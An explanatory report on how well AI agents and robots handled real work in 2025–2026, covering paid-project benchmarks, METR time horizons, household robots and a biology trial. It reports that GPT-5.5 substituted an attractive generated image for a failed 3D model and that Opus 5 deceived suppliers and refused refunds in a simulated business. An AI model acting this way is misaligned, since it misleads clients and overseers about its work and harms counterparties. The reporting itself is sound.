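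A low success rate can greatly raise the cost of each acceptable result. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. Professionals were paid an average of about $580 per project. Someone would also have had to check all the agent's results to find the acceptable ones, since agents are poor at judging their own work.

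The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. One project shows how such a judge could go wrong. A client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model, so it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator instead. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed the problem, but the automatic judge might not, because it is as bad at using professional software as the agents it grades.

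Projects with many files that must agree, such as the plans and 3D model of a house, are still among the hardest. The index also leaves out conversations with the client and jobs that last for months, which are common in work on a water supply. Other tests of office work are less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

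### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures agents' progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the time skilled people take to complete it. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. The agents can run commands and test their own code, and a program or a person marks the result.

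METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Project Vend model, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show how far the model exceeds that limit.

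A builder would want much better odds than 50 per cent. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The method assumes that the probability of success falls smoothly with the length of the task:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 give *b* ≈ 0.58. If the curve holds for very short tasks, the model reaches 95 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes or less. Even 95 per cent reliability at each step would be far too low for a 200-step project, unless something else caught the errors. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, the model would still have about a 43 per cent chance of completing a task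 that takes a person eight hours.

Time horizons measured on software may not apply to other work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon in software could easily fail at a 10-minute job on a building site. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents can finish some digital art projects in minutes when a person would need hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to report time horizons.

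### Robots in rooms they haven't seen

A robot can do well in a laboratory because it has practised with the same table, lighting and objects. A better test is to put it somewhere new. *π0.5* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes such a test of a model of the same name, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The company collected training data from about 100 homes, then had the robot tidy kitchens and bedrooms in other homes, for example by putting dishes in the sink or clothes in a basket. The more homes the training data covered, the better the robot did in unfamiliar ones. With about 100, it did nearly as well as a robot trained in the test home.

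It still made mistakes. It could not manage some drawer handles, its arm could block its view of a spill it was meant to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. These are failures of dexterity, perception and perhaps memory. In November 2025 the company reported that letting a later model practise by trial and error had roughly halved its failures on some of the hardest tasks. The later model also folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. The developer reported these results itself, as V-JEPA 2's did.

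Andon Labs tried to test planning separately from dexterity with Butter-Bench, in which language models decide only what a robot should do next in simple household jobs, such as bringing someone the butter. According to *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026), people completed the tasks 95 per cent of the time, and the best model 40 per cent. The models had a poor sense of space, and some kept turning the robot until they lost track of which way it was facing. When the battery ran low, some wrote long, theatrical messages about their existence. The jobs needed very little skill with objects, so greater dexterity would not have closed most of this gap.

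Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) instead tested whether an AI could help people with no robotics experience. Eight such employees, in two teams of four, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with their own software. The team that could use Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the other team finished six. Claude's team also took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its advantage was largest in connecting computers to the robot and its sensors, a job with a lot of confusing and partly wrong advice online. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball entirely by itself. With only four people on each team, a good deal of the difference could be due to who was on which team.

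### Whether written advice conveys skill

A much larger trial had a less favourable result for AI advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models. Both groups then attempted a series of biology tasks by hand in a real laboratory.

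Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The models they used do very well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to treat such tests as a measure of what people can do with the answers. It also fits what Collins found about laser builders.

The advice may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

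Good advice might also fail because a novice understands an instruction but lacks the steady hands to carry it out, or because the novice doesn't notice that something has gone wrong and so never asks about it. A model that could watch through a camera might help with the second problem but would do less for the first. In Project Fetch, by contrast, Claude could write the missing software itself, so the team didn't have to turn its advice into a physical skill. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the numbers may be different with current ones.

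### Where the gaps have narrowed

Between 2025 and 2026, agents improved most at work they can do entirely on a computer. Missing knowledge is now rarely the main obstacle in such work. For example, the agents in the Remote Labor Index have knowledge of how 3D models of houses work, but they still can't inspect a model from every side and see that a wall is in the wrong place.

Memory has improved less evenly. An agent does better when its tools keep the records than when it has to realise for itself that a record exists. Claudius improved once it could always see what it had paid, whereas Luna had a written attendance policy and didn't look for it for months. Seeing an employee walk in late usually reminds a person of a forgotten rule, but nothing in Luna's instructions connected lateness to the policy.

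The latest claims about physical work are striking but hard to assess. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 could control physical robots on tasks for which it had no specific training, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A video shows robots under its control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. Anthropic also says it did better than most specialised systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If a general model can do this, perception and dexterity may improve much faster than they did in 2025. But the video doesn't show how often the robots failed, and a simulation doesn't test a robot against physical problems such as a sticky drawer. Success on tasks the model wasn't trained for also doesn't show that it could work in an unfamiliar place, such as a stranger's kitchen.

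In real businesses, agents' judgement about people has changed the least. Claudius gave in to customers in 2025, and Luna gave in to employees in 2026 despite running on a much more capable model. Yet models can be hard on people in simulated businesses. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and paid one that had gone out of business, whereas Opus 5 deceived suppliers and refused refunds. A good manager has to judge when to be firm, as with an employee who is late for the seventeenth time, and when to be generous, as with one whose train broke down.
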